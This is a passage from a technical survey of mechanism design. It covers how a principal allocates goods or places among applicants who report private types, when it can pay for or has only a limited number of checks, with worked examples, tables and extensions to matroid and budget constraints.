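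### A merit stage and a lottery

Erlanson and Kleiner show how to carry out the rule in two stages. In the first, the merit stage, agents who report a type above the upper cutoff get a good if their reports are among the m highest. Agents who report a type between the two cutoffs get one only if their reports are among the k highest. The principal checks up to k of these winners, and anyone caught lying gets nothing. In the second stage, the remaining goods go by lottery to agents below the upper cutoff who have not yet won. For some distributions there is also a band just above the lower cutoff in which the m highest reports win on merit, but the running example has none.

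| Reports in the running example | Probability | Merit stage | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest below 0.350 | 0.043 | Nobody wins | Both goods |
| Highest above 0.350, second-highest below 0.453 | 0.386 | The highest wins after a check | One good |
| Second-highest above 0.453 | 0.571 | The two highest win, and the principal checks one of them | None |

The lottery keeps weak agents honest. An agent of type 0.1 gives up its place in the lottery if it claims a high type, so the principal can leave some high claims unchecked without attracting false ones. Without the lottery, φ would be zero and the principal would have to check everyone who wins on merit.

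The lottery has to favour agents between the cutoffs. Every type below the upper cutoff must win through the lottery with the same overall probability φ, but agents between the cutoffs enter it less often because they sometimes win on merit, and when they do enter, somebody else has already taken a good. In the running example, if an agent between the cutoffs competes with one below 0.350 for the last good, the agent between the cutoffs has to win between 63% and 76% of the time, and more often the higher its report. Two agents from the same range can toss a fair coin.

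When two agents win on merit, the principal also has to check the higher report more often. If it chose between them with a fair coin, a false claim of 1 would escape the check half the time that at least one rival reported more than 0.453, and so would succeed with probability (1 − 0.453²)/2 = 0.398. This is more than the guarantee of 0.348, so the lowest types would lie. One rule that works is to check the second-highest report, s, with probability (4s − 1)/(6s) and the highest report otherwise. The probability of checking s is one third at s = 0.5 and rises to one half as s approaches 1. A false claim then succeeds with probability 0.348, whatever type the agent claims.

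### Why the rule is optimal

The three limits imply that a merit-with-guarantee rule is optimal. For any incentive compatible rule with guarantee φ, W must stay within all three limits, so the rule's payoff is at most the area under the lowest of them. The merit-with-guarantee rule with the same φ reaches exactly that area, so its payoff is at least as high.

The harder part is to show that a rule with these probabilities exists. In each case there must be enough goods left for the lottery, and the principal must be able to spread its k checks so that every report has the required risk of being checked. Border's conditions, which settled the single-good case, assume a fixed supply, but here the number of goods in the lottery and the set of agents who can enter it both depend on the reports. Erlanson and Kleiner adapt a network-flow method from Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2013) to prove that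 both requirements can always be met. They also show that the principal only has to check agents who win in the merit stage, not those who win the lottery.

The principal still has to choose φ, which can't exceed m/n, the level at which it gives out everything by lottery. Setting φ below (m − k)/n is never worthwhile, because the principal then couldn't give out all its goods. When all m goods go out, at least m − k winners go unchecked, and each of the n agents can win unchecked with probability at most φ. In the example, φ must therefore be between 1/3 and 2/3.

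Between these values, a higher guarantee has two opposite effects. It lets more strong agents win unchecked, which raises the checks limit, but it also reserves more goods for weak agents, which lowers the guarantee limit. Because the payoff is the area under the lowest limit, the best φ is the one at which a small increase adds as much area in one place as it removes in the other. With a lower cutoff a and an upper cutoff b, the condition that Erlanson and Kleiner derive can be written as

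∫₀ᵃ F(t) dt = ∫ₐᵇ (1 − F(t)) dt

The left-hand side is what the principal loses by reserving goods for agents below a, and the right-hand side is what it gains from agents between a and b. The left-hand side is positive whenever a is above the lowest type, so b must be greater than a. A single cutoff is therefore never exactly optimal in this model, though the loss from using one may be tiny.

In the running example, the guarantee and checks limits meet where a³ = 3φ − 1, and the checks and goods limits meet where 1 + b − 2b² = 3φ. Together with the condition above, these equations give φ = 0.34764, a = 0.350 and b = 0.453, and both areas are then about 0.061. The best guarantee is only slightly above the minimum of one third, so the principal accepts weak agents about as rarely as it can while still giving out both goods.

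### A limit compared with a price

When each check cost 0.08, the best rule for these three agents also used 0.96 checks on average, and its winners were worth 1.224 in total, compared with 1.223 under a limit of one check. The small difference arises because a principal who pays for each check can make two when several agents report high types and none when the reports are low, while one limited to a single check can't save an unused check for a harder case.

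Brzustowski and Erlanson find that the difference disappears as the number of agents grows. The good in their model is divisible, like an allowance for carbon emissions, and the principal has an ideal amount for each agent, who always wants more. With many agents, the principal can presumably predict fairly well how many large claims it will receive, so it gains little from being able to adjust the number of checks afterwards.

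A divisible good also lets the principal do without the lottery that indivisible goods, such as permits or places, require. Under the best rule in this model, an agent who reports less than a cutoff gets the cutoff amount without a check. The principal randomly checks some of the agents who report more. Those who pass get the full amount they reported, and those who aren't checked get less than they reported. The cutoff amount gives weak agents a reason not to exaggerate, as the lottery does for indivisible goods, and the reduction for unchecked claims makes lying less profitable.

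### Why reports must stay secret

The merit-with-guarantee rule is incentive compatible but, unlike the rules for priced checks, not ex-post incentive compatible, so an agent who learns the other reports may gain by lying.

Suppose an agent of type 0.2 learns that its two rivals have reported 0.9 and 0.8. If it is honest, the rivals get both goods. If it claims 0.85, it takes second place. Under the schedule above, the principal checks a second-highest report of 0.85 with probability 2.4/5.1, or 47%, so the lie succeeds 53% of the time. Erlanson and Kleiner show that no other way of assigning the checks would remove the incentive to lie. When m rivals are above the upper cutoff, an honest weak agent is certain to get nothing, while at least one of the m winners always goes unchecked.

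An agent who doesn't know the other reports has to average over all possible cases. The chances for an agent with a type below 0.350 who is considering a false claim of 1 are as follows.

| The two rivals | Probability | Chance of winning if honest | Chance of winning with a false claim of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.453 | 0.205 | 0.59 | 0 |
| One above 0.453 | 0.496 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Both above 0.453 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.46 |
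| Average | | 0.348 | 0.348 |

An agent does better by being honest when its rivals are weak, because there are then goods to allocate by lottery and the principal is certain to check a lone high claim. If both rivals are strong, the agent does better by lying. Honesty and lying do equally well on average only because the agent can't tell which case it is in.

The principal therefore has to collect sealed reports and reveal nothing about them until every agent has committed to its own. It can't use the procedure Chua and colleagues proposed for priced checks, which questions agents in turn and lets later ones hear the earlier answers. Even a vague leak can make lying worthwhile, because an agent who hears only that the other applicants are unusually strong learns that the last case in the table is more likely. When agents arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, the principal needs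 a different rule, and *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) works one out.

Secrecy does not help if agents start with the wrong beliefs. The averages in the table use the true distribution of types, but a low-type agent that overestimates its rivals would expect to gain by lying even if it had learned nothing. With priced checks, this mistake wouldn't matter.

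A principal who can't keep reports secret can use the weighted coin rule instead. Under that rule, a false claim succeeds one third of the time whatever the rivals report, and an honest agent always wins at least that often. The rule is therefore ex-post incentive compatible, as long as nobody sees the result of the toss before reporting. In the running example it yields 1.167, compared with 1.223 for the optimal rule. The principal therefore loses at most about 0.056 by protecting against leaks and mistaken beliefs, which is a quarter of the optimal rule's gain over a pure lottery.

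## What one more check is worth

Checks can be costly or limited in three ways. The principal may pay c for each check and make as many as it likes, as in the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues. It may have a budget of checks that it only has to meet on average, as when an agency runs the same competition every month and can carry unused checks forward. Or it may be limited to k checks, however strong the claims turn out to be.

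### A price and an average budget

The same rules are best whether each check has a price or the average number of checks is limited. Suppose the best rule at price c makes K checks on average. No rule that makes K or fewer checks on average can pick better winners. If one did, it would also do better at price c, because its winners would be worth more and its checks would cost no more. A principal with an average budget can therefore look for the price at which the best rule uses exactly that budget. This price, which economists call the multiplier on the budget, is the rate at which the winners' total value rises as the budget grows.

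In the running example (three agents, two goods, uniform types), the best rule at any price per check favours two agents and gives both the same cutoff x. On average, it makes 2 − 3x + x² checks, and its winners are worth a total of 1.25 − x³/2 + x⁴/4. Averaging one check requires a cutoff of (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The winners are then worth about 1.2275, and the implied price per check is x²/2, or about 0.073.

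| Average number of checks | Cutoff | Winners' total value | Implied price of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 1.163 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 1.2275 | 0.073 |
| 1.5 | 0.177 | 1.247 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.250 | 0 |

With a hard cap of one check, the best rule yields 1.2231, which is 0.0044 less than with an average budget of one. The capped principal makes only 0.957 checks on average, because it has no use for a check when all three reports are below 0.350. A principal with an average budget of 0.957 would get 1.2242, so unused checks account for 0.0033 of the gap, or about three quarters. The remaining 0.0011 arises because an average budget of one lets the principal vary the number of checks, making none 38% of the time, one 24% of the time and two 38% of the time.

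Being able to carry checks forward is worth more if reports might leak, because a principal whose checks are capped may then have to fall back on the weighted coin, which is worth 1.167. The average budget's advantage could then be as large as 0.06.

### Why the first check does most of the work

| Hard cap | Payoff | Gain from the last check added |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1.000 | – |
| One check | 1.223 | 0.223 |
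| Two checks | 1.250 | 0.027 |

In the running example, the first check provides 89% of the total possible gain from checking, because the possibility of a single check deters all three agents from lying. If an agent with a low type falsely claimed to be type 1, the principal would catch it about 65% of the time. Across the three agents, these risks add up to almost two checks, but one check is enough because each risk is calculated assuming the other two agents are honest. Checking one agent at random, without asking for claims, would add only 0.125.

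Another check would correct little, because with one check the principal makes mistakes only among agents who report less than 0.453, and choosing the wrong one of two weak agents does little harm.

### A large pool of proposals

These returns fall quickly partly because the example is small. When there are many proposals, the number of proposals above any given value stays close to its average, and a simple rule approximates the best one.

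Let μ be the share of proposals that the principal accepts (m/n) and κ the share that it can check (k/n), with κ no larger than μ. Suppose the principal always accepts the top share s and gives every other proposal the guarantee φ. A false claim to be in the top share must not succeed more often than φ, so the principal has to check each top proposal with probability 1 − φ. Counting the places and then the checks gives

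s + (1 − s)·φ = μ

s·(1 − φ) = κ

Subtracting one equation from the other gives φ = μ − κ, so the top share is s = κ/(1 − μ + κ). The guarantee φ is the lowest that makes sense under Erlanson and Kleiner's bound, (m − k)/n. With three agents the best guarantee was slightly above this bound, but the difference disappears in a large pool.

Suppose there are 100 proposals with uniform types, 30 places and 10 checks. The guarantee is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the top share is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The principal accepts the top 12.5 proposals on average and checks each of them with probability 0.8. The other 87.5 share 17.5 places by lottery, so each wins with probability 0.2. The top proposals have an average type of 0.9375 and the others 0.4375, so the value per proposal in the pool is

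0.125 × 0.9375 + 0.875 × 0.2 × 0.4375 ≈ 0.194

| Rule (100 proposals, 30 places, 10 checks) | Value per proposal in the pool |
|---|---|
| Lottery for all 30 places | 0.150 |
| Check the top 10, draw lots for the other 20 places | 0.185 |
| Accept the top 12.5, check 80% of them, draw lots for the rest | 0.194 |
| Full information | 0.255 |

In a real pool of 100, the number of proposals above 0.875 varies. If there were 16, the principal couldn't check 80% of them, because that would take almost 13 checks. Under a simpler rule that avoids this problem, the principal accepts 20 proposals by lot before asking for any reports. The other 80 then compete for 10 places, and the principal checks every winner. This never takes more than 10 checks, and a false claim never wins, whatever the others report.

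The 20 proposals chosen by lot are worth 10 in total on average, and the best 10 of the other 80 are worth about 9.32, for a total of about 19.32. No rule for 100 proposals can beat the large-pool figure of 19.375, because chance variation in the number of strong proposals can only tighten the limits on goods and checks. The simple rule therefore gains more than 4 over a pure lottery and is within about 0.055 of the best possible. The same approach would do worse in the running example, where accepting one agent by lot and checking the better of the other two yields 1.167, while the best rule yields 1.223.

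Under the simple rule, an extra check lets the principal fill one more place by competition instead of by lot. With 11 checks, the principal would accept 19 proposals by lot instead of 20, and the other 81 would compete for 11 places. Taori similarly finds that when agents arrive one at a time and places outnumber checks, a check is worth exactly as much as being able to fill one more place selectively.

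### When later checks keep their value

For uniform types, the large-pool rule is worth

μ/2 + κ·(1 − μ)/(2·(1 − μ + κ))

per proposal. The value of one more check is the slope of this expression in κ, which equals (1 − s)²/2. Since 1 − s is the cutoff x for a sure place, this is x²/2, the same formula as for the implied price in the running example.

| Checks (100 proposals, 30 places) | Guarantee φ | Accepted for certain | Total value | Value of one more check |
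|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 15.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 25.5 | 0 |

Here the first 10 checks bring only 42% of the possible gain, and the thirtieth is still worth about 0.25. The cutoff can't fall below 0.7, because there are places for only the top 30%, so every check helps to fill a place with a strong proposal. In the running example, two of the three agents win, and the principal only has to avoid rejecting the wrong one. The rule of thumb that a few checks are nearly enough is therefore safer when most proposals will be accepted than when most will be rejected.

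### Buying and sharing checks

Erlanson and Kleiner take the number of checks as given and don't address how many a principal should buy. Brzustowski and Erlanson and Taori also keep the number fixed. According to the tables here, with 100 proposals and 30 places, a principal who can buy checks in advance for 0.30 each should buy about 20. It should buy all 30 if each costs less than about 0.245, and none if each costs more than 0.50.

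In the running example, the principal should buy exactly one check if the price is between 0.027 and 0.223. At a price of 0.08, it ends up with 1.143 after paying for the check, compared with 1.148 if it could wait for the reports and pay only for the checks it made. Paying in advance makes little difference here, but it can matter a great deal when the threat of an audit deters misreporting so well that few audits take place. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) counts the whole budget needed to make the threat credible, even though no audits take place at the equilibria where it evaluates costs. It finds that this budget plus the overpayments to users who misreport is no higher than the total cost without an auditor, in some cases subject to a mild condition on the fine.

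Under the large-pool formula, the value of one more check depends only on κ/(1 − μ), the number of checks per rejected proposal, so two programmes that share a team of inspectors should have the same ratio. Suppose each programme receives 100 proposals with uniform types, one accepts 30 and the other 60, and they have 22 checks between them. The programme that rejects 70 should get 14 checks and the one that rejects 40 should get 8. An even split would lower the combined gain from checking only slightly, from about 9.17 to 9.07, so it is good enough to share the checks roughly in proportion to rejections.

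Other models assume diminishing returns to verification, whereas the allocation models derive them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners of AI systems who pay for verification before the system acts. Each further unit of verification reduces the weight on a proxy measure by the same proportion, and the total cost rises with the square of the amount bought. The first small amount therefore costs almost nothing, so some verification is worth buying whenever there is a problem for it to reduce. This result depends on the assumed cost curve and may not hold for an overseer who has to hire a whole inspector before making any checks.

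### Punishment and expectations

All these values assume that a liar loses the good and nothing more. With a harsher punishment, fewer checks are needed. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study a principal who gives m goods to the agents with the highest scores, makes at most k checks and can fine anyone it catches. Let f be the fine, measured in units of what the good is worth to an agent. If the principal checks k of the m winners at random, a liar who would otherwise have lost gets the good with probability 1 − k/m and pays the fine with probability k/m. Lying doesn't pay if

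(1 + f)·k/m ≥ 1

In the running example, a fine equal to the value of the good would let the principal reach the full 1.25 with one check. With 30 places and 10 checks, the fine would have to be twice the value of the good, and it would be worth as much as 20 more checks. The principal would no longer need a lottery to keep weak agents honest. This assumes perfect checks, because a fine this large would be hard to defend if inspections sometimes wrongly failed honest agents.

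The calculations also assume that each agent expects the others to be honest. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, drop this assumption and judge an audit policy by the worst equilibrium it allows. In their model, agents receive larger payments for claiming higher types and pay a penalty if an audit exposes a lie. If everyone claims the top type, the audits are spread over the whole population, and each agent faces a risk of only k/n. Everyone lying is then an equilibrium under any policy the principal can afford, as long as

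k/n ≤ (top payment − next payment)/penalty

With payments of 1 and 2 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is one audit for every four agents. Below that, extra audits bring in penalties but can't rule out universal lying. Above it, the principal can rule out universal lying by threatening to concentrate audits on agents who claim the top type whenever there are more of them than the known distribution predicts. The effect of extra audits is much less gradual here than in the tables above, where even the first check helps.

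The best rule under a hard cap on checks is also vulnerable to agents who overestimate their rivals. In a large pool, a simple rule that accepts some proposals by lot and checks all the other winners avoids this problem and performs almost as well.

Agents also have to believe that the principal can make the checks. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) studies an inspector and a firm that deal with each other repeatedly. When there is no audit, the firm can't tell whether the inspector was unwilling or unable to do one. Each missed audit makes limited capacity seem more likely, and deterrence can stay weak even if the inspector is willing to act. An audit that finds nothing wrong can interrupt this process by showing that the inspector can audit. In the running example, a principal with an average budget of one makes no checks 38% of the time. If agents are unsure of its capacity,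 it may therefore need to make some checks that the optimal rule would skip.

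## Limits on which proposals can be accepted together

So far the principal could accept any m agents. In practice, two proposals may need the same telescope, a funder may have to stay within a budget, or a new sensor may be useless without the software that reads it. The principal then has to choose one of the permitted sets of agents.

An agent still cares only about its own acceptance. A false report r succeeds with probability P(r) − Q(r) whatever the list contains, so the incentive condition doesn't change. The list affects only which allocations the principal can choose.

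The checking rule for several identical goods also works for any list of allowed combinations of proposals, as long as raising a report never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The principal checks a winner only if that agent would have lost by reporting the lowest type. Reporting truthfully is then still best for an agent, even one who knows all the other reports, and no other way of enforcing the same allocation uses fewer checks on average.

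### At most one from each group

Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the running example want to build on the same site, so the principal can accept only one of them. Agent 3 has no rival for the other good. If each check costs 0.08, the principal should accept agent 3 unchecked, which is worth 0.5, and treat agents 1 and 2 as in the example with two agents and one good, which is worth 0.608. The total is 1.108, compared with 1.148 when any two agents can win.

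Splitting the problem like this is optimal for any number of groups. Types are independent, so the reports from one group carry no information about another. If a rule made one group's outcome depend on other groups' reports, the principal could replace those reports with random draws from the same distributions without changing the group's incentives or its average payoff. The principal can therefore treat each group as a single-good problem with its own favoured agent.

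A hard cap on checks joins the groups again. Take four agents with uniform types, in two groups of two, and a single check. If the principal reserves the check for one group and tosses a coin in the other, it gets 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.167. It does better if the reports decide where the check goes:

- In each group, the higher report wins if it is above 0.618. Otherwise a coin toss picks the winner.
- The principal checks a winner who reported more than 0.618. If both groups have one, a coin toss decides which of the two it checks.

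An honest agent with a low type wins if its rival is below 0.618 and the coin favors it, which happens with probability 0.309. If it falsely claims to be type 1, it escapes the check only when the other group also has a high winner and the coin picks that winner to be checked. This happens with probability (1 − 0.618²)/2, which is also 0.309, so the lie gains nothing. The payoff is 1.255, compared with 1.333 under full information. A better rule may exist, because Erlanson and Kleiner prove that their merit-with-guarantee rule is optimal only for the case where any m agents can win together.

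### The best rule when each check has a price

With a price per check, there is a best rule for any list of permitted sets, as long as the worth of a set is the sum of its members' types. The derivation starts from the payoff used for several identical goods,

E[Σ pᵢ(t)·(tᵢ − cᵢ)] + Σ cᵢφᵢ

which doesn't depend on the list. Let dᵢ be the amount by which agent i's type falls short of its cutoff t*ᵢ, or zero if it doesn't. The cutoff was chosen so that this shortfall is equal to the checking cost on average. Every type of agent i wins with probability at least φᵢ, so

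cᵢφᵢ = E[dᵢ]·φᵢ ≤ E[dᵢ·Pᵢ(tᵢ)]

The payoff is therefore at most E[Σ pᵢ(t)·sᵢ], where

sᵢ = tᵢ − cᵢ + dᵢ = max(tᵢ, t*ᵢ) − cᵢ

Each agent's score, as in the rule of Chua and colleagues, is the larger of its net value and its critical value. No rule can do better than choosing, for every possible set of reports, the permitted set with the highest total score.

The principal can reach this bound by doing that and checking only the winners who would have lost with the lowest report. An agent's types below t* all have the same score, so they all win with the same probability, which is the guarantee. The inequality above then holds with equality. In the running example, the two highest scores sum to 1.148 on average, as before.

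Chua and colleagues prove the result for identical goods. The extension to other lists is a worked derivation, not a theorem from their article. It also covers a principal who only has to keep the average number of checks within a budget, since such a budget acts like a price per check, but it does not cover a hard cap.

### Matroids and greedy choice

Finding the set with the highest total score is easy for some lists and hard for others. The easy ones include matroids. Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction*, give the standard definition, which has two conditions:

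- Removing agents from a permitted set leaves a permitted set.
- If one permitted set is smaller than another, the principal can add some member of the larger set to the smaller one and still have a permitted set.

Accepting any m agents fits this definition, and so does accepting at most one from each group. Another example is a set of proposals that each need a laboratory to themselves. Suppose A and D can use only laboratory 1, C can use only laboratory 2, and B can use either. The principal can accept any pair except A and D.

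In a matroid, the principal can go through the agents from the highest score to the lowest, accepting each one who can be added to those already accepted. If the scores are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for D, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, the principal accepts A, skips D and accepts B. No other permitted set has a higher total score.

To see why this always works, suppose some other permitted set had a higher total than the greedy one. If both sets are ranked by score, there must be a first position, say the third, at which the other set has the better agent. The other set's top three and the first two greedy choices are both permitted sets, so by the second condition, one of those three agents can be added to the first two greedy choices. But that agent has a higher score than the third greedy choice, so the principal would have accepted it earlier.

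Greedy choice uses only the order of the scores. Accepting an agent displaces at most one other, so the principal never has to decide whether one excellent proposal is worth more than two good ones.

### Proposals of different sizes

If proposals need different amounts of money from a single budget, accepting one can displace several others. Suppose the budget is 10 and three proposals cost 6, 5 and 5, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Accepting the highest-scoring proposal first leaves no room for another, so the total score is 0.9. The other two fit together and total 1.2. Ranking by score per unit of money leads to the same mistake, since 0.9/6 is more than 0.6/5. The sets of proposals that fit the budget don't form a matroid, because neither of the smaller proposals can be added to the larger one.

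Choosing the most valuable set of proposals that fits within a budget is called the knapsack problem. Even when the principal knows every value, no known method solves all large cases quickly. The difficulty is often mild in practice, though. With 100 proposals, a budget of 1,000 units, and costs in whole units, a standard method that builds up the answer one proposal at a time needs about 100,000 steps.

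The principal still chooses the feasible group of agents with the highest total score. Suppose there are two places, and agent 1 needs both while agents 2 and 3 need one each. Agent 1's type is uniform between 0 and 2, the others' types are uniform between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. If the reports are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2, agent 1's score is 1.12. Agent 2's score is 0.82 and agent 3's is the critical value of 0.32, for a total of 1.14. The principal therefore accepts agents 2 and 3 and checks only agent 2. This yields 1.02 after the cost of the check, while accepting agent 1 would have yielded 1.12 after a check. As with a single favoured agent, the principal accepts this loss because giving agent 3 a place without a check saves more in other cases.

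If the principal chooses proposals with a shortcut instead of an exact method, a higher report must never hurt the agent who makes it, or the checks described above stop working. Accepting agents in order of score per unit of money meets this condition, though it may not select the best set of proposals. All of this assumes that the principal knows each proposal's cost. Otherwise, an agent could also improve its chances by understating the cost.

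### Proposals that are worthless apart

Suppose a sensor and its software are worth t₁ + t₂ together and nothing separately. The types t₁ and t₂ are both uniform between 0 and 1, a check costs 0.08, and the principal can spend the money on something else worth 1. Under the score rule, the principal accepts the pair when the two scores add up to more than 1.

| Reports | Probability | Decision | Agents the principal checks |
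|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 0.76 | 0.058 | Accept | None |
| One above 0.76 | 0.365 | Accept | The one above 0.76 |
| Neither above 0.76, total above 1.16 | 0.065 | Accept | Both |
| All other reports | 0.513 | Reject | None |

This gives the principal 1.117 on average. It would get 1.099 if it always checked both partners before accepting them, and 1.167 with full information.

The threshold argument for identical goods begins by giving the highest types the largest chance of acceptance. That step fails here because the principal can't raise one partner's chance without raising the other's. For example, an agent of type 0.05 wins if its partner is type 0.9, but two partners of type 0.55 lose. The derivation with scores avoids this step because it compares whole sets instead of ranking individual agents.

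But the derivation works only if the pair's worth is the sum of the two types. If it is their product, or the lower of the two, the value of a better sensor depends on how good the software is, so the principal can't replace all of the sensor's types below a cutoff with one fixed score.

The table also shows that two weak partners can win unchecked by agreeing to claim 0.9 each. If both report more than 0.76, each would have won without its own high report, so the principal checks neither. The incentive condition doesn't rule this out because it assumes that everyone else is honest, yet partners who win or lose together have an obvious reason to cooperate. In this example, the principal can fix the problem by checking one of the two at random whenever both report more than 0.76. This catches every joint lie that would have turned a rejection into an acceptance, and it lowers the payoff by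 less than 0.005.

### Which chances of acceptance are possible

With a hard cap, the principal has to spread a fixed number of checks over different cases, and the score derivation no longer applies. Erlanson and Kleiner's proof instead starts from the chances P(t) and Q(t) and shows that some allocation produces them. Extending the proof to other lists requires knowing which chances an allocation can produce.

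Not all proposals can be accepted together. Alaei and colleagues give an example with one good and two agents, each independently equally likely to have a high or low type. The principal can't promise both agents that they will win whenever their type is high. That would require giving high types one good on average, but at least one agent has a high type only three quarters of the time, so high types can receive at most 0.75 goods on average.

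Border's 1991 conditions, which settled the single-good case, are tests of this kind. In their general form, they apply to every collection of types, including collections that contain different types for different agents or leave out the highest types. For each collection, the average number of goods allocated to agents with those types can't exceed the probability that at least one such agent is present.

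For a matroid, Alaei and colleagues replace that probability with the average number of agents from the collection whom the principal could accept together. In the running example, the limit for all types above 0.5 is 1.375 if any two agents can win, and 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 if agents 1 and 2 compete for the same site. They also show that every possible set of chances comes from a lottery over greedy rules, which rank the types in a fixed order and accept agents in that order. In 2013, Che, Kim and Mierendorff extended Border's theorem to several goods with upper and lower quotas, such as a requirement that at least one good goes to agent 1 or agent 2.

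When P(t) rises with the type and the number of goods is fixed, testing only collections of the form "all types above t" is enough. Erlanson and Kleiner show that this is not enough if the number of goods depends on the reports, as it does in the lottery stage of their rule. In their example, two agents each have a low or high type with equal probability.

| Goods available | Agent 2 low | Agent 2 high |
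|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 low | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 high | 2 | 0 |

Suppose agent 1 should win 25% of the time whatever its type, and agent 2 should win 25% of the time with a low type and 50% with a high one. These chances pass the test for every collection of high types. But when agent 2 has a high type, a good is available only if agent 1's type is low, which happens half the time. Agent 2 must take that good every time to reach 50%, so agent 1 never wins with a low type. Detecting the problem requires testing the collection of agent 1's low type and agent 2's high type, which should receive 0.375 goods on average although only 0.25 are available.

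*Greedy Allocations and Equitable Matchings* (2022) shows that greedy rules still generate all the possible chances when supplies vary with the reports, provided the limits have diminishing returns for every set of reports. Diminishing returns means that adding a type to a larger collection raises its limit by no more than adding it to a smaller one.

Proposals accepted together need a different kind of test. Suppose two partners are each strong or weak with equal probability, and the principal accepts the pair half the time overall. It can accept the pair 70% of the time when the first partner is strong and 70% of the time when the second is strong, but it can't raise both figures to 80%. In *Reduced-Form Allocations with Complementarity*, Lang (2022) finds the complete test for two agents who share an outcome, provided that at least one has only two possible types. Some terms in this test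 are negative. Partners gain together, whereas with a single good, a higher chance for one agent leaves less for the other.

For larger problems of this kind there is probably no usable test. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2015), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, count a list of conditions as usable if a computer can quickly recognise and test each condition, even if the list is enormous. Assuming a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, they prove that no usable list exists for three kinds of problem:

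- The principal accepts all the agents or none. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the example of a new school, which everyone can use once it exists.
- Each agent wants a particular pair of items, and no two winners can share an item.
- Agents are links in a network, and the accepted links must not form a closed loop.

The last case is a matroid, so the conditions found by Alaei and colleagues describe it, but some of the limits in those conditions are extremely hard to calculate. Choosing the best links is easy for any given set of reports, but averaging over all possible reports is hard. Gopalan and colleagues therefore don't show that good rules are hard to use in these cases. They also point out that approximate versions of Border's theorem cover all three, though these leave agents a small incentive to lie.

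### Where an optimal rule is known

In this table, "open" means that neither the theorems above nor the score derivation covers the case.

| Permitted sets | Price per check or average budget | Hard cap on checks |
|---|---|---|
| Any m agents | Proved: m favoured agents | Proved if all types have the same distribution: merit-with-guarantee rule |
| One from each group | Proved: a favoured agent in each group | Open |
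| Other matroids | Derived: highest total score, found greedily | Open |
| Different sizes, one budget | Derived: highest total score, which can be hard to find | Open |
| All-or-nothing sets worth the sum of their types | Derived: highest total score, but vulnerable to joint lies | Open |
| Sets whose worth is not a sum | Open | Open |

For any list, a principal with a hard cap can still use the simple rule for large pools. It accepts some agents by lot in advance, then adds the best permitted group of at most k others, checking all of them. Reserving the only check for one of the two groups, as in the example above, is one such rule.

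### When agents care about more than their own acceptance

Computer scientists have studied checking in problems where agents have preferences over many outcomes. They usually aim to maximize the agents' own total value, and they often accept an approximate answer.

One example is a combinatorial auction without money, in which each bidder wants one of several bundles of goods. A government might license companies to sell in certain sets of cities and then inspect their stock there. Inspection stops a bidder from overstating the value of the bundle it wins, but doesn't check its claims about the bundles it didn't win. The principal can still choose the best allocation if each bidder wants a single known bundle, but not if bidders would accept any of several, because a bidder can then misstate its interest in one bundle to get another. In that case, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee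 more than half of the best possible total value.

If no bundle has more than two goods, a greedy rule achieves at least a third of the best possible total. The principal repeatedly accepts the highest remaining bid that shares no goods with those already accepted and comes from a bidder who hasn't won yet. Each accepted bid displaces at most three bids from the best allocation, two through shared goods and one from the same bidder, and none of them is higher than the accepted bid.

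In *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) ask how few agents the principal needs to check when any agent may care about any outcome. Suppose the principal wants to place a facility on a road so that nobody lives too far from it. The best place is halfway between the two homes that are farthest apart, so the principal only has to check those two addresses. If one is false, the principal ignores that report and starts again with the remaining agents. The liar still benefits from the facility but has no influence on where the facility goes.

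Their more general rule chooses an outcome at random, with a probability proportional to its total reported value raised to a power ℓ. A high power makes the best outcome very likely. The principal then draws ℓ names, with repeats allowed, in proportion to how much each agent's report contributed to the chosen outcome, and checks the agents it has drawn. An agent who exaggerates more is therefore more likely to face a check. If the principal wants at least a share 1 − ε of the best total, it needs at most

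ln(number of outcomes)/ε

checks, however many agents there are. Honesty is then only approximately optimal for each agent, to within the same share ε. For one hospital with five possible sites and an error of 10%, the formula gives about 16 checks, even if 10,000 residents report their preferences.

Fotakis and colleagues also prove that any truthful rule that guarantees a fixed share of the best total needs a number of checks that grows at least logarithmically with the number of outcomes. This is partly because of the incentive condition. If one more high claim raises an outcome's chance by 10 percentage points, the principal must check each such claim at least 10% of the time. Stricter requirements can remove the savings. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) considers a public project that must go ahead exactly when enough agents support it. If honesty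 must also be obviously best, or nearly so, the principal must check almost every agent in some cases.

The logarithmic bound doesn't help a principal who wants to accept 10 of 100 proposals. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose them, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 30.5. With an error of 10%, the formula gives 305 checks, about three times the number of proposers. The rule would never check more than 10 different agents here, because a proposer who cares only about its own acceptance contributes nothing to an outcome in which it loses. But a principal who can check all 10 winners doesn't need an approximation, since it can accept the 10 highest reports and check each one. Selective verification saves checks when there are few outcomes and many agents care about each one.

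## Proposals that arrive one at a time

The rules so far all compare reports before anyone wins. An employer who has to answer each candidate before the next one applies can't do this, and neither can a funder that decides on applications as they come in. The principal may miss a better proposal later if it accepts a decent one early, but it may end up with something worse if it holds out.

### One good and irrevocable decisions

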